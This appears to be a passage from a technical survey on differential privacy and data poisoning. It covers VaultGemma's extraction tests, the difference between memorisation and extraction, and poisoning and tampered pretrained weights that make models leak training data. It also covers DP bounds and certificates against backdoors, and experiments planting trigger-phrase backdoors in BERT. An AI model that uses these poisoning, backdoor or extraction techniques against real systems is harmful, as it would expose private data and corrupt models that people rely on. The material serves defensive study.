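Google ran a simpler test on VaultGemma, trying to extract its training data. The developers took about a million samples from the training set, spread evenly across its sources. They gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. They counted a sample as memorised if the two differed by no more than 10%. *VaultGemma* reports that the test detected no memorisation, while every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some of its training data.

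VaultGemma's lower quality may partly explain its result. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, against 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size, and a model that has learned fewer facts has probably memorised less text too. Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones because Google changed its training methods, but this cannot explain VaultGemma's result because its developers used the older methods from Gemma 2.

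Finding no memorisation in a million samples is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. VaultGemma's training data had roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so by this rough calculation some 38,000 of them could still be extractable. The test was also limited to long, nearly verbatim passages, so it would miss a phone number that the model produced in a new sentence. It did not cover membership inference, which does not require the model to reproduce anything.

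The null result also doesn't confirm that ε is 2. An attack with no successes gives a lower bound of zero on ε, which is consistent with ε = 2, ε = 200 or no privacy at all. Only the proof supports ε = 2. The test is reassuring mainly because it would probably have exposed a gross error in the implementation.

### Why memorisation is not extraction

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that DP limits memorisation and extraction differently. In one common sense, a model has memorised a text if it predicts that text better because the text was in its training data. An attacker has extracted a secret only if they obtain it without already knowing it.

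Memorisation can be measured with a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability the model gives to the correct next token. For any such score, including a record in differentially private training can raise the record's average score by at most tanh(ε/2), ignoring δ. This bound is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.96 at ε = 4, so it is almost no constraint at the larger values of ε common in deep learning.

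For extraction, the limit depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Let κ be the attacker's chance of success without the record, counting everything the attacker already knows and every guess the attacker may make. Then

$$P(\text{extraction}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

At ε = 2, an attacker who could already guess a patient's diagnosis correctly 10% of the time might be right up to 74% of the time after seeing the model. The chance of guessing a random nine-digit number in one try stays below one in a hundred million.

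Some repeated data therefore remains protected. If a sequence appears seven times in VaultGemma's training set, its effective ε is 14, which puts no meaningful limit on membership inference. But an attacker with one guess at a random nine-digit number in that sequence would still succeed at most 0.12% of the time. That limit rises quickly with more copies, reaching about 50% at ten, and an attacker who can check many guesses needs fewer copies.

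Auditors therefore have to choose canaries that are hard to guess. In a simulation by Che and colleagues at ε = 1, an attack extracted an easily guessed canary 41% of the time, even though the privacy guarantee held. It extracted a canary with 1,024 equally likely values only 1% of the time. An auditor who counted successes with the first canary might report a violation that never happened.

A model can also memorise a text that nobody can extract. Che and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-410m, on data that made 256 candidate secrets look almost equally likely. A test based on the model's loss always identified the text with the true secret, but a list of 16 guesses contained the secret in only one of 16 trials.

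It is more worrying when a membership test misses secrets that an attacker can extract. Researchers fine-tuned two larger models to output a short secret only after a special trigger phrase. The models produced the secret in at least 98% of attempts with the trigger, but never when prompted with the words that preceded it in its original document. The best standard membership test detected between 8% and 23% of these secrets while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The models were trained without differential privacy, and the attack assumes that whoever runs the training is dishonest, so the result mostly matters to regulators and customers who rely on an outside audit.

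The same researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410m with honest private training, using ε between 0.05 and 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. They extracted nothing, and the memorisation score never exceeded 0.006. Without a privacy limit, the score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight.

### Secrets that appear many times

Noor and colleagues tested repetition more thoroughly in the experiment described earlier, which used 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers. Without DP, the number of copies needed for extraction varied widely between models of similar size. Among values that appeared five times, they extracted 46.9% from Gemma-2-2B and 16.4% from LLaMA-3.2-1B. At 20 copies, they extracted 94.7% from LLaMA but only 7.7% from Gemma-3-1B and 6.3% from VaultGemma. There is evidently no number of copies that is safe for every model.

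With DP, the attack failed in the 9,600 attempts at ε = 5 mentioned earlier. It also failed at ε = 3 and ε = 8, and at ε = 5 when the researchers sampled ten answers per secret instead of taking only the model's most likely one. The 9,600 attempts are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because a quarter of them targeted values that appeared once, which models trained without DP hardly ever revealed either. The 960 attempts on values with 50 copies are more informative, because every model trained without DP revealed close to half of those values or more.

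Some of the private models had also learned very little. VaultGemma's accuracy on a language task with three possible answers fell to 32.4%, no better than guessing, and a model that performs this badly is unlikely to have learned anyone's phone number. But Gemma-2-2B still scored 73.8% on the same task, and attackers recovered nothing from it either, so poor learning cannot fully explain why the attacks failed.

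The experiment also supports the distinction between memorisation and extraction. In several non-private models, a membership test separated planted values from unseen ones almost perfectly. But across the models trained without noise, the same kind of test was barely better than chance at predicting which planted values the attack would extract. A developer therefore has to attempt extraction to find out whether a model will reveal secrets.

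### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who can add records to the training data can make a model leak more about other people's records. The attacker aims to make the victim's record affect the model as much as possible. Adding copies of that record would not help, because the model would then learn it whether or not the victim had contributed it.

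The simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a majority vote among the most similar training images. The attacker adds images that leave the vote nearly tied, so that the victim's image, if present, decides it. The classifier's answer reveals whether the image was there. Neural networks have no exact tie, but poisoned records that contradict the target have a similar effect. By adding eight of them to a standard image dataset, or 0.02% of the data, Tramèr and colleagues raised the share of members they could identify from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 64 poisoned sentences and some control over the text before the secret, they cut the median number of guesses needed to extract a six-digit number from a language model from 9,018 to 230.

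Poisoning raised the privacy risk most for the records that had been safest. Membership inference attacks normally work best on outliers, and the poison turned ordinary records into outliers. An audit with typical canaries can therefore underestimate the risk to typical people when an attacker contributes training data.

Poisoning also works on models that read private records in their input instead of training on them. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that makes predictions from a table of examples. At a 1% false positive rate, adding poisoned examples raised the share of members identified from 9.9% to 75.4%. They then protected the examples with a version of PATE, the noisy-voting method described earlier. This reduced an attack without poisoning to near chance at both ε = 1 and ε = 10.

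### Why the guarantee survives poisoned data

The DP inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those in which an attacker supplied some of the records. Let D′ contain all the attacker's records and everyone else's except the victim's, and let D be D′ plus the victim's record. D and D′ are neighbours, so the usual limit applies to whatever the attacker learns about the victim.

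In DP-SGD, poisoned records can change the model so that the victim's gradient becomes unusually long and points in an unusual direction. The program still clips that gradient to length C and adds the same amount of noise. At most, the attacker can make the victim's gradient reach length C every time it is used, and the privacy proof already assumes this.

Poisoning can remove the safety margin between ordinary leakage and the proved limit. This hardly matters at ε = 1, because the limit itself is strict. But at ε = 8 the limit permits quite strong attacks, and developers who choose such values often count on real attackers doing much worse than the limit allows.

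Attackers can also remove that margin by tampering with a pretrained model. Developers commonly download a model and fine-tune it on private data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that whoever supplies the model can alter its weights so that it captures individual fine-tuning examples, which can later be reconstructed. When the victim fine-tunes with DP, the tampered model allows attacks that come close to the proved limit. The guarantee still holds, since the proof makes no assumption about the starting weights, but Feng and Tramèr conclude that loose guarantees are unsafe unless the developer trusts the model's source.

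Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a related attack in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*. They tampered with language and image models to make membership inference much more successful after fine-tuning, and the attacker only had to query the fine-tuned model. *PreCurious* (2024) showed that fine-tuning only a small part of a model, or stopping early, does not keep the data reasonably safe when the starting model has been manipulated, contrary to a common assumption.

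### Loss Landscape Poisoning and the claim to bypass DP

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic results so far. The attacker knows the format of a record, such as a form with a Social Security number, but not the number in it. The attacker adds training records that raise the model's loss on wrong numbers in that format, while the victim's own record lowers the loss on the right one. The true number becomes a lone exception, and the model memorises it.

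Researchers targeted 100 secrets in each of nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, and counted a secret as strongly exposed if the model gave it a probability above 50%. Before the attack, at most 1% of secrets were strongly exposed. When the attacker could alter both the training objective and the data, 99% to 100% were. When the attacker could only add data, 54% to 100% were. In federated learning, one malicious participant among ten exposed between 83% and 100% of the secrets held by the others. None of these models was trained with differential privacy.

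Al Mamun and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small with DP-SGD, using the version of the attack that alters the training objective. The model never produced the secret when prompted. They report, however, that a different attack succeeded against DP-SGD. It ranks candidate numbers by how sharply the model's loss rises around each one. The table gives the results for the single secret they tested. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the true secret stood out from the wrong candidates.

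| Noise multiplier | Stated ε | Validation loss | Score of the true secret | Ranked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | No |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | No |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | No |
| 0.01 | infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | No |
| 0.001 | infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | Yes |

The attack ranked the true secret first only where ε was infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. The noise multiplier in the last row is about 6,000 times smaller than VaultGemma's. At ε = 10, the true secret scored below the average wrong candidate.

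Al Mamun and colleagues do not report δ or the unit of privacy, nor do they say how many records carried the secret in this test or how many candidates they ranked. These details would matter if the attack had worked at ε = 10. If several records carried the secret, its effective ε would be several times the stated one. The number of candidates matters because a single guess at a random nine-digit number is still very unlikely to succeed at ε = 10, but if the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities to a hundred, the same ε puts no meaningful limit on the chance of success.

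The DP guarantee covers ranking candidate secrets by their loss exactly as it covers ordinary prompting. Anyone with the weights can calculate the loss for any candidate, so the ranking is post-processing of the weights. The paper's explanation for its result, that DP limits each record's influence on the weights but not the shape of the loss around a secret, is therefore mistaken.

Their point about usefulness is stronger, since the validation loss at ε = 10 was nearly seven times as high as in the last row. But this may be due more to the set-up than to DP. Their main experiments with GPT-2 used batches of 64 examples. If the DP test did too, the noise vector at ε = 10 was about 70 times the clipping length, compared with 0.04 times for VaultGemma. Much larger batches would have allowed the same ε with far less damage.

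Weak noise also fails when there is no poisoning. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B with a noise multiplier of 1/256, chosen so that the model would match the loss of ordinary training. Under fairly realistic assumptions, the resulting guarantee was μ ≈ 572 on the bell-curve scale described earlier, which puts no meaningful limit on an attacker. The noise did weaken the attack on most types of canary, but when the canaries were made of synthetic text, the attack still identified more than 75% of members at a 25% false positive rate.

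## Why a private learner resists small numbers of poisoned records

The differential privacy inequality limits both how much a model reveals about a record and how much that record can affect the model. One poisoned record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extends this limit to attackers who change several records and pursue almost any measurable goal.

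### From one record to many

In their set-up, the attacker picks a cost C that is low when the finished model is what the attacker wants. C could be the squared distance between the model's weights and some target weights, or the model's loss on a few test items with false labels chosen by the attacker. Private training is random, so the attacker can only aim to lower the expected cost J, which is C averaged over the noise. The attacker knows the training set and the algorithm but not the noise it will draw.

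Suppose that δ is 0 and the cost is never negative. Consider all the models whose cost exceeds some value a. By the definition of DP, changing one record can shrink the probability of getting such a model by at most a factor of e^ε. This holds for every a, and the expected cost is the integral of these probabilities, so the same factor applies to it:

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty P\big(C(M(D)) > a\big)\,da \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\int_0^\infty P\big(C(M(D')) > a\big)\,da = e^{\varepsilon} J(D').$$

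An attacker who changes k records could make the changes one at a time. Each intermediate dataset is a neighbour of the one before, so the factor applies k times. For a poisoned dataset D̃ this gives

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D).$$

The attacker therefore has to change at least (ln τ)/ε records, rounded up, to cut the cost to 1/τ of its clean value. A tenfold cut takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, 2 records at ε = 2 and 1 record at ε = 8. A real attack may need many more, but at ε = 8 the theorem doesn't rule out a tenfold cut with a single record. A developer would need ε below about 0.009 to guarantee that the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments could not achieve a tenfold cut.

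For a backdoor, the probability of success is easier to interpret than an expected cost. If the backdoor would appear by accident in 1 in 10,000 clean training runs, then at ε = 0.1 an attacker who poisons 24 records can raise that probability to at most 0.11%, and one who poisons 50 can raise it to at most 1.5%. With 100 records, this bound exceeds 100%. The theorem still guarantees that the attack fails with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000, but that is too low to be useful to a developer.

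### Why VaultGemma's guarantee runs out after 11 sequences

DP-SGD has a δ above 0, and this term grows quickly. Each of the k changes adds another δ, and every later change multiplies what has built up so far by e^ε. The general formula for group privacy turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into the following guarantee for k records:

$$\big(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\big).$$

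Once the second number reaches 1, the guarantee is empty, because no probability can exceed 1. For VaultGemma, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence, the second number is below two in a million for 5 sequences, 0.59 for 11 and 4.7 for 12. The formula therefore sets no limit on an attacker who controls more than 11 of the model's roughly 12.7 billion training sequences. The version by Ma and colleagues adds up the δ terms exactly instead of rounding them up, so it still limits an attacker who controls 12. It also implies that an attacker might reduce the cost to zero, which is impossible when δ = 0.

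Eleven sequences may come from fewer than eleven documents, because Google sampled some sources up to seven times. Two poisoned pages from such a source could fill 14 sequences.

This calculation is pessimistic because it uses only the two published numbers. A developer who knows the training settings can calculate the effect of k records directly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) presents a framework that does this for DP-SGD. An attacker's records affect a training step only if they enter its batch, and j such records can move the sum of gradients by at most j clipping lengths. Batches are random, so j follows a binomial distribution, and a program can calculate how much these shifts can change the distribution of finished models.

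A rough version of this calculation, using the bell-curve approximation described earlier, gives a much better limit for VaultGemma. Adding 12 sequences can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 22 percentage points, adding 50 by at most about 76, and adding 100 by at most about 98. These are estimates and not guarantees, because the approximation is less reliable at a noise multiplier as low as VaultGemma's. They suggest that the model has some provable resistance to a few dozen poisoned sequences but none to 250.

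### What counts as one change

The number of poisoned records a guarantee covers depends on its definition of neighbouring datasets. Under the add-or-remove definition, flipping the labels of 10 images counts as 20 changes, because each flip removes one record and adds another. Under the replacement definition, the same edits count as 10 changes, but the guarantee may not cover extra records added to the dataset.

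Some kinds of tampering fit neither definition well. An attacker might alter every image in a dataset too slightly for anyone to notice. Under either definition, this counts as changing the whole dataset, so the limit no longer constrains the attack. With language models, the attacker usually acts before the developer cuts the text into sequences. Depending on how the developer packs documents together, one added document could shift the sequence boundaries in the text after it and change many sequences. A guarantee for one changed sequence would then not cover one added document.

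### Private and robust estimation

Robust statistics deals with a problem similar to data poisoning, which is how to make estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is wrong. John Tukey and Peter Huber began to develop the field systematically in the 1960s. The median salary in a company is a robust estimate because one absurd entry barely moves it, whereas the same entry can change the mean by any amount.

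Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, started from robust estimators to build private ones. Their method, propose-test-release, proposes a limit on how far one record can move the answer, tests privately whether the limit holds for the actual data, and releases a noisy answer only if it does. To estimate the spread of a dataset, for example, the method counts how many records would have to change to move the answer substantially, and adds noise to that count. With 10,000 records, it answers only if the noisy count is above about 86.

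The test is necessary because a robust estimator is not automatically private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Robustness guarantees assume that the clean data comes from a well-behaved distribution, whereas a privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset. A robust estimator may also limit the influence of outliers only, but a private one has to limit the influence of ordinary records too.

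Two teams independently found a general conversion that avoids both problems. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, start with any robust estimator and ask, for every possible answer t, how many records would have to change for the estimator to return t. Their private algorithm then picks an answer at random, with probability

$$P(t) \propto e^{-\varepsilon\, \text{len}(t)/2},$$

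where len(t) is that number of records. Changing one record alters len(t) by at most 1, which makes the choice private for every dataset.

The median shows why robustness makes the result accurate. Suppose a company has 101 employees with different salaries. Moving the median up ten places in the ranking requires changing ten records, so at ε = 1 the salary ten places up is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as likely to be output as the true median. With the mean, changing a single record can produce any answer, so every wrong answer is almost as likely as the right one and the output is useless.

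Asi and colleagues also proved that, for one-dimensional quantities, the lowest error a private estimator can achieve matches, up to a constant factor, the lowest error of an estimator that withstands about (log n)/ε corrupted records out of n. The theorem applies when δ = 0, the quantity lies in a known range and ε is well above (log n)/n, which is about 0.001 for 10,000 records. The conversion assumes ε below 1. With d dimensions, the match weakens by a factor of about d, so the result is informative for a handful of parameters but not for a billion weights.

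The conversion is also far too slow to run in general, because it has to consider every possible answer and every way of reaching it. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) presents the same conversion and makes it efficient for some important problems. Its algorithm for learning a d-dimensional bell curve is private, withstands close to the largest possible fraction of corrupted records, and needs a number of records that grows with d². Earlier efficient algorithms with both properties needed about d^3.5.

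Hopkins and colleagues say the equivalence holds for "nice enough" problems, and give an example where the standard conversion wastes data. For estimating a mean with small error in every coordinate, the general proof requires a number of records that grows in proportion to d, but a closer analysis of a particular robust estimator shows that far fewer are enough.

Private estimators are robust because of group privacy, but usually only to a small number of bad records. Robust statistics normally aims to withstand a fixed fraction of bad data, such as 1%. In *Privacy Induces Robustness*, Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) worked out what a private algorithm needs to reach that level. If an algorithm with δ = 0 gives a bad answer with probability β on clean data, it gives one with probability at most e^(kε)β after k records are changed. Withstanding 10,000 bad records in a million at ε = 1 therefore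 requires β to be below e^(−10,000). Some of the best private estimators achieve such failure rates, at least in theory. A developer can't achieve them by rerunning an ordinary algorithm and keeping the best answer, since every run uses more of the privacy budget.

The same theorem requires δ to be exponentially small. Otherwise the protection ends at around ln(1/δ)/ε records. For VaultGemma this is 11.5 records, which agrees with the limit calculated above.

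Statisticians now use the link between robustness and privacy in both directions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the step from robustness to privacy to build new estimators, and the reverse step to prove limits on what fast private algorithms can do.

None of this makes DP-SGD a strong defence for large networks. The theorems are about estimating a fixed quantity from well-behaved data, where success means getting close to the true value. A backdoored network can be very accurate on average and still misbehave on inputs that contain the trigger. The theorems also apply to small values of ε, but a common choice in deep learning is ε = 8, which makes 1/ε an eighth of a record.

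### Certificates for single predictions

The theorem by Ma and colleagues limits an average over many possible models. Someone who relies on a malware filter would rather know whether poisoning could have caused its verdict on a particular file. A robustness certificate proves that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, obtained such certificates from DP-SGD. They train many models on the same data, each with fresh noise and fresh random batches, and let the models vote on each input. Let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained model votes for the winning label, and p₂ the same for the runner-up. Private training limits how far r changed records can lower p₁ or raise p₂, so the winner stays ahead if

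$$e^{-\varepsilon_r}(p_1 - \delta_r) > e^{\varepsilon_r} p_2 + \delta_r,$$

where (ε_r, δ_r) is the guarantee for r changes. The certified radius is the largest r that passes this test. For example, if p₁ is 90%, p₂ is 5%, δ is 0 and ε is 0.1 per record, the prediction survives 14 changed records.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates them from the votes and allows for sampling error. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they trained 500 models on samples of 10,000 images. They reported that 52.21% of Fashion-MNIST test images were both correctly classified and certified against 80 changes, compared with at most 27.23% for earlier methods.

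Those figures rest on a faulty proof. To handle r changed records, the proof raises the probability that a batch contains at least one of them, but it assumes that together they can move the sum of gradients by only one clipping length. Three of the attacker's records in the same batch can move the sum by three clipping lengths. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out the mistake and gives a simple correction, which divides the noise multiplier by r.

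That correction is safe but very cautious, because it treats every batch with any poisoned record as if it contained all of them. With 80 poisoned records and batches of about 128 from 50,000 images, about 90% of the affected batches contain exactly one. Tracking how many are in each batch avoids both the original mistake and the excess caution. A rough version of this calculation suggests that the original mistake was small in practice: for 80 changes at the noise level of the Fashion-MNIST comparison, the faulty proof understates the attacker's influence by about 10%. The published radii may therefore be nearly right, but they need to be recomputed before they can serve as certificates.

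### Voting over separate parts of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2021, certifies predictions against poisoning without adding noise. The developer splits the training data into N parts by a fixed rule, trains an ordinary model on each part and lets the models vote. A poisoned record falls into one part and can corrupt only that part's model, so r poisoned records can change at most r votes. If 70 of 100 models vote for one label and 30 for another, 19 poisoned records can't change the result, because the vote would be 51 to 49 at worst.

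This is the same argument that makes PATE private, but without noise on the vote it gives no DP guarantee.

The 2026 framework makes the two kinds of certificate easy to compare. For CIFAR-10 it uses a noise multiplier of 3, batches of 128 and eight passes over the data. With so much noise and such small batches, DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, and the certificate simplifies to

$$r < \frac{z(p_1) - z(p_2)}{2\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} \approx 0.048.$$

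Here q is the chance that a record enters a batch, T is the number of steps, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The table shows the formula's results if all the other votes go to a single rival.

| Share of votes for the winner | Changes survived with DP-SGD | Changes survived with 100 separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 19 |
| 90% | 26 | 39 |
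| 99% | 48 | 48 |

For the same share of votes, models trained on separate parts of the data withstand more changes than DP-SGD when a prediction is contested. DP-SGD catches up when the models nearly agree, and it has no fixed limit, whereas a vote among 100 parts can never withstand more than 49 changes. The DP-SGD figures count additions and removals, so an edited record counts as two changes, but with separate parts it counts as one if it stays in the same part.

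The comparison leaves out the models' accuracy. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 100 parts leaves each model only 500 images, which lowers accuracy and so reduces agreement. With DP-SGD, every model can learn from all the data, but the training adds heavy noise. If the developer trains all of the network's roughly 11 million weights at these settings, the noise vector is about 78 times the clipping length, compared with 0.04 times for VaultGemma. More training would help the models learn but would weaken the certificates. Going from 8 passes over the data to 15 would reduce the 26 in the table to 19.

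### Certificates against backdoors

A certificate against poisoning applies to one fixed input, so it does not cover that input once an attacker adds a backdoor trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* covers the poisoned records and the trigger together by adding noise during both training and testing. The models train with DP-SGD, and each then classifies a noisy copy of the test image, a technique known as randomized smoothing.

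Privacy accounting already has tools for adding up the effects of several noisy steps, and the framework treats the noisy input as one more step. For each ε, the program calculates the smallest δ for which the whole procedure meets the definition, where neighbours now differ in both the training records and the test image. Writing this as δ(ε), the prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

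The first term is the winning label's lowest possible probability under the attack. The second is the lowest possible combined probability of all labels other than the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 1, the runner-up cannot overtake the winner. The program checks each mix of additions and removals separately, so a certificate for r changes takes r + 1 checks. For DP-SGD with additions and removals, the framework's certificate is provably the best possible without using details of the particular model.

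A small trigger added to the test image only slightly reduces the number of poisoned records a prediction can survive, because the squares of the trigger's effect and the poisoning's effect add up in the bell-curve approximation. A CIFAR-10 prediction with 99% of the votes survives 48 poisoned records when the test image is untouched. It survives about 44 if the attacker can also change the image by up to the standard deviation of the input noise, and about 24 if the limit is twice that. The framework measures the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.

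Typical triggers are large by that measure. One of the MNIST experiments uses input noise of 0.2 and allows changes of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a three-by-three patch from black to white is a change of size 3, fifteen times the limit. The certificates therefore cover faint patterns spread over an image but not the small, bright patches common in backdoor research. More input noise would extend the certificates to larger triggers but make the images harder to recognise.

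The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on a public set of photographs. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new accounting certified more correct predictions against poisoning than the earlier method for DP-SGD. The framework also produced combined certificates for poisoned data and altered inputs, both with DP-SGD and with separate parts. Another experiment on MNIST covered attackers who alter training images only slightly. Adding noise to the training images hides much of a faint alteration, so each altered image no longer has to count as a complete replacement. All these certificates assume that the pretrained weights are clean, so they don't cover an attacker who poisoned the pretraining.

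### The cost of a thousand models

The number of models limits how strong a certificate can be. If 1,000 models all agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that the true probability is at least 99.3%. At the CIFAR-10 settings above, that certifies against 51 changes. Certifying against 64 would take about 6,100 models in full agreement. The models can be trained in parallel and in advance, but training so many is impractical at the size of VaultGemma. Training each model on a separate part of the data takes much less computation, since 100 models that each train on a hundredth of the data together process about as many examples per pass as one ordinary model.

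Training many models on the same records also weakens the privacy guarantee. At these settings, a single model has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is very strict. Releasing 1,000 such models would weaken the guarantee to about ε = 7, because someone who saw them all could average out much of the noise. The robustness certificate would still depend on the small ε of a single run, because the attacker poisons the data once and the proof concerns how each run responds to that change. A developer could keep the models secret and publish only the winning labels, which would leak less when the vote is lopsided.

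## How private training fares against poisoning and backdoors in experiments

The proofs in the previous section cover only small numbers of poisoned records, but in experiments private training often withstands more. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy is the reason. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee needs both clipping and noise, but clipping alone might stop an attack.

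### Clipping as a defence

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tried DP-SGD as a defence against poisoning, "regardless of the privacy provided". They chose it because it shortens long gradients and blurs their direction. A poisoned example usually contradicts what the model has learned from clean data, so its gradient tends to be longer than a clean example's and to point in a different direction.

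Their main test was an attack with a single poisoned record. After the model had learned from clean data, the attacker added the record to a further round of training to make the model misclassify one chosen test item. The record kept its correct label and looked normal to a person. On a dataset of shopping records, the attack succeeded against 46.6% of targets with ordinary training and 9.3% with tight clipping and no noise. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping alone cut the success rate to 1.3%, and clipping with a noise multiplier of 0.8 cut it to zero. On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy.

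Attackers who could add more records still succeeded against more than 94% of targets on the shopping data, despite the clipping. They needed an average of 1.1 records with loose clipping and 5.4 with tight clipping. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 reduced their success rate to 7.1%, but the model also lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Adding 40 randomly mislabelled examples for every 100 clean ones lowered accuracy by 2.8% for an ordinary model and 1.1% for one trained with gradient clipping. A stronger attack lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8% and one clipped model's by 21.7%. This attack's 4,320 poisoned images included 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat. Clipping shortens each copy's gradient, but these gradients all point the same way, so their sum remains large.

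### The objection

In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) replied that DP itself is not the defence. To study privacy without clipping, they used objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss function before training and then finds the weights that minimise the altered loss. As ε grows, the method turns into ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from the privacy noise.

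They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they replaced five training examples with copies of that image under the wrong label. They then measured the loss on the image and calculated a vulnerability score:

$$V = \frac{\text{loss(private, poisoned)} - \text{loss(ordinary, clean)}}{\text{loss(ordinary, poisoned)} - \text{loss(ordinary, clean)}}$$

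A perfect defence scores 0, and ordinary training scores 1.

| ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary training) | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 |

The score rose as privacy became stronger. Clipping without noise did better, with a median score of 0.24 at the best of four clipping lengths. At that length, clipping beat ordinary training in 60% of cases, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. Oprea and Jagielski concluded that clipping probably explained the earlier success of DP-SGD.

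However, the score counts damage from private training as damage from poison. Suppose ordinary training gives an image a loss of 0.01 on clean data and 0.03 on poisoned data, while private training gives 0.20 on both. The poison has no effect on the private model, yet its score is 9.5. Five records among roughly 11,500 barely change an ordinary model's loss, so the score's denominator is small and a modest loss of accuracy produces a very high score. The clipping results fit this explanation, because the tightest clipping lowered accuracy to 88.0% and raised the median score to 5.7.

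The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem by Ma and colleagues, as Oprea and Jagielski point out. The theorem compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski's score uses ordinary training as its baseline. That is the right comparison for a developer considering DP purely as a defence, because it matters little whether privacy or poison caused the model to misread an image. The two also found that privacy and poisoning tend to reduce accuracy on the same images.

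### What clipping and noise each do

A short calculation shows why DP-SGD needs both operations to resist a group of poisoned records. Suppose k records all push the weights in one direction, each at the full clipping length C. Over T steps, each record takes part about qT times, so their total pull is kqTC. The noise in that direction partly cancels from step to step and adds up to only about σC√T. The ratio of pull to noise is

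$$\frac{k\,q\,T\,C}{\sigma\,C\sqrt{T}} = \frac{k\,q\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

Without clipping, one record could have an arbitrarily large effect on a training step. In one run by Hong and colleagues, poisoned gradients were on average 7.5 times as long as clean ones with ordinary training, but only 1.1 times as long with DP-SGD. Without noise, a few poisoned records whose gradients point the same way can determine what the model learns wherever the clean data does not counteract them. With both clipping and noise, the attacker needs more records, but the ratio of poisoned signal to noise grows in proportion to the number of poisoned records, k, because the noise stays the same.

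In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (2021), Xu, Wang and colleagues tested the two operations separately and together. They planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model, by adding the trigger phrase "differential privacy" to fewer than 0.5% of the training texts and mislabeling them. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Dataset | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
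|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| Questions | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% |

So noise helps, at least when combined with clipping. But the noise multipliers were only 0.005 to 0.1, too small for a useful privacy guarantee, so the results support DP-SGD's clipping and noise as a defence rather than DP itself. Tighter clipping alone is sometimes enough. On a smaller network trained on the encyclopedia entries, it cut the attack's success rate from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

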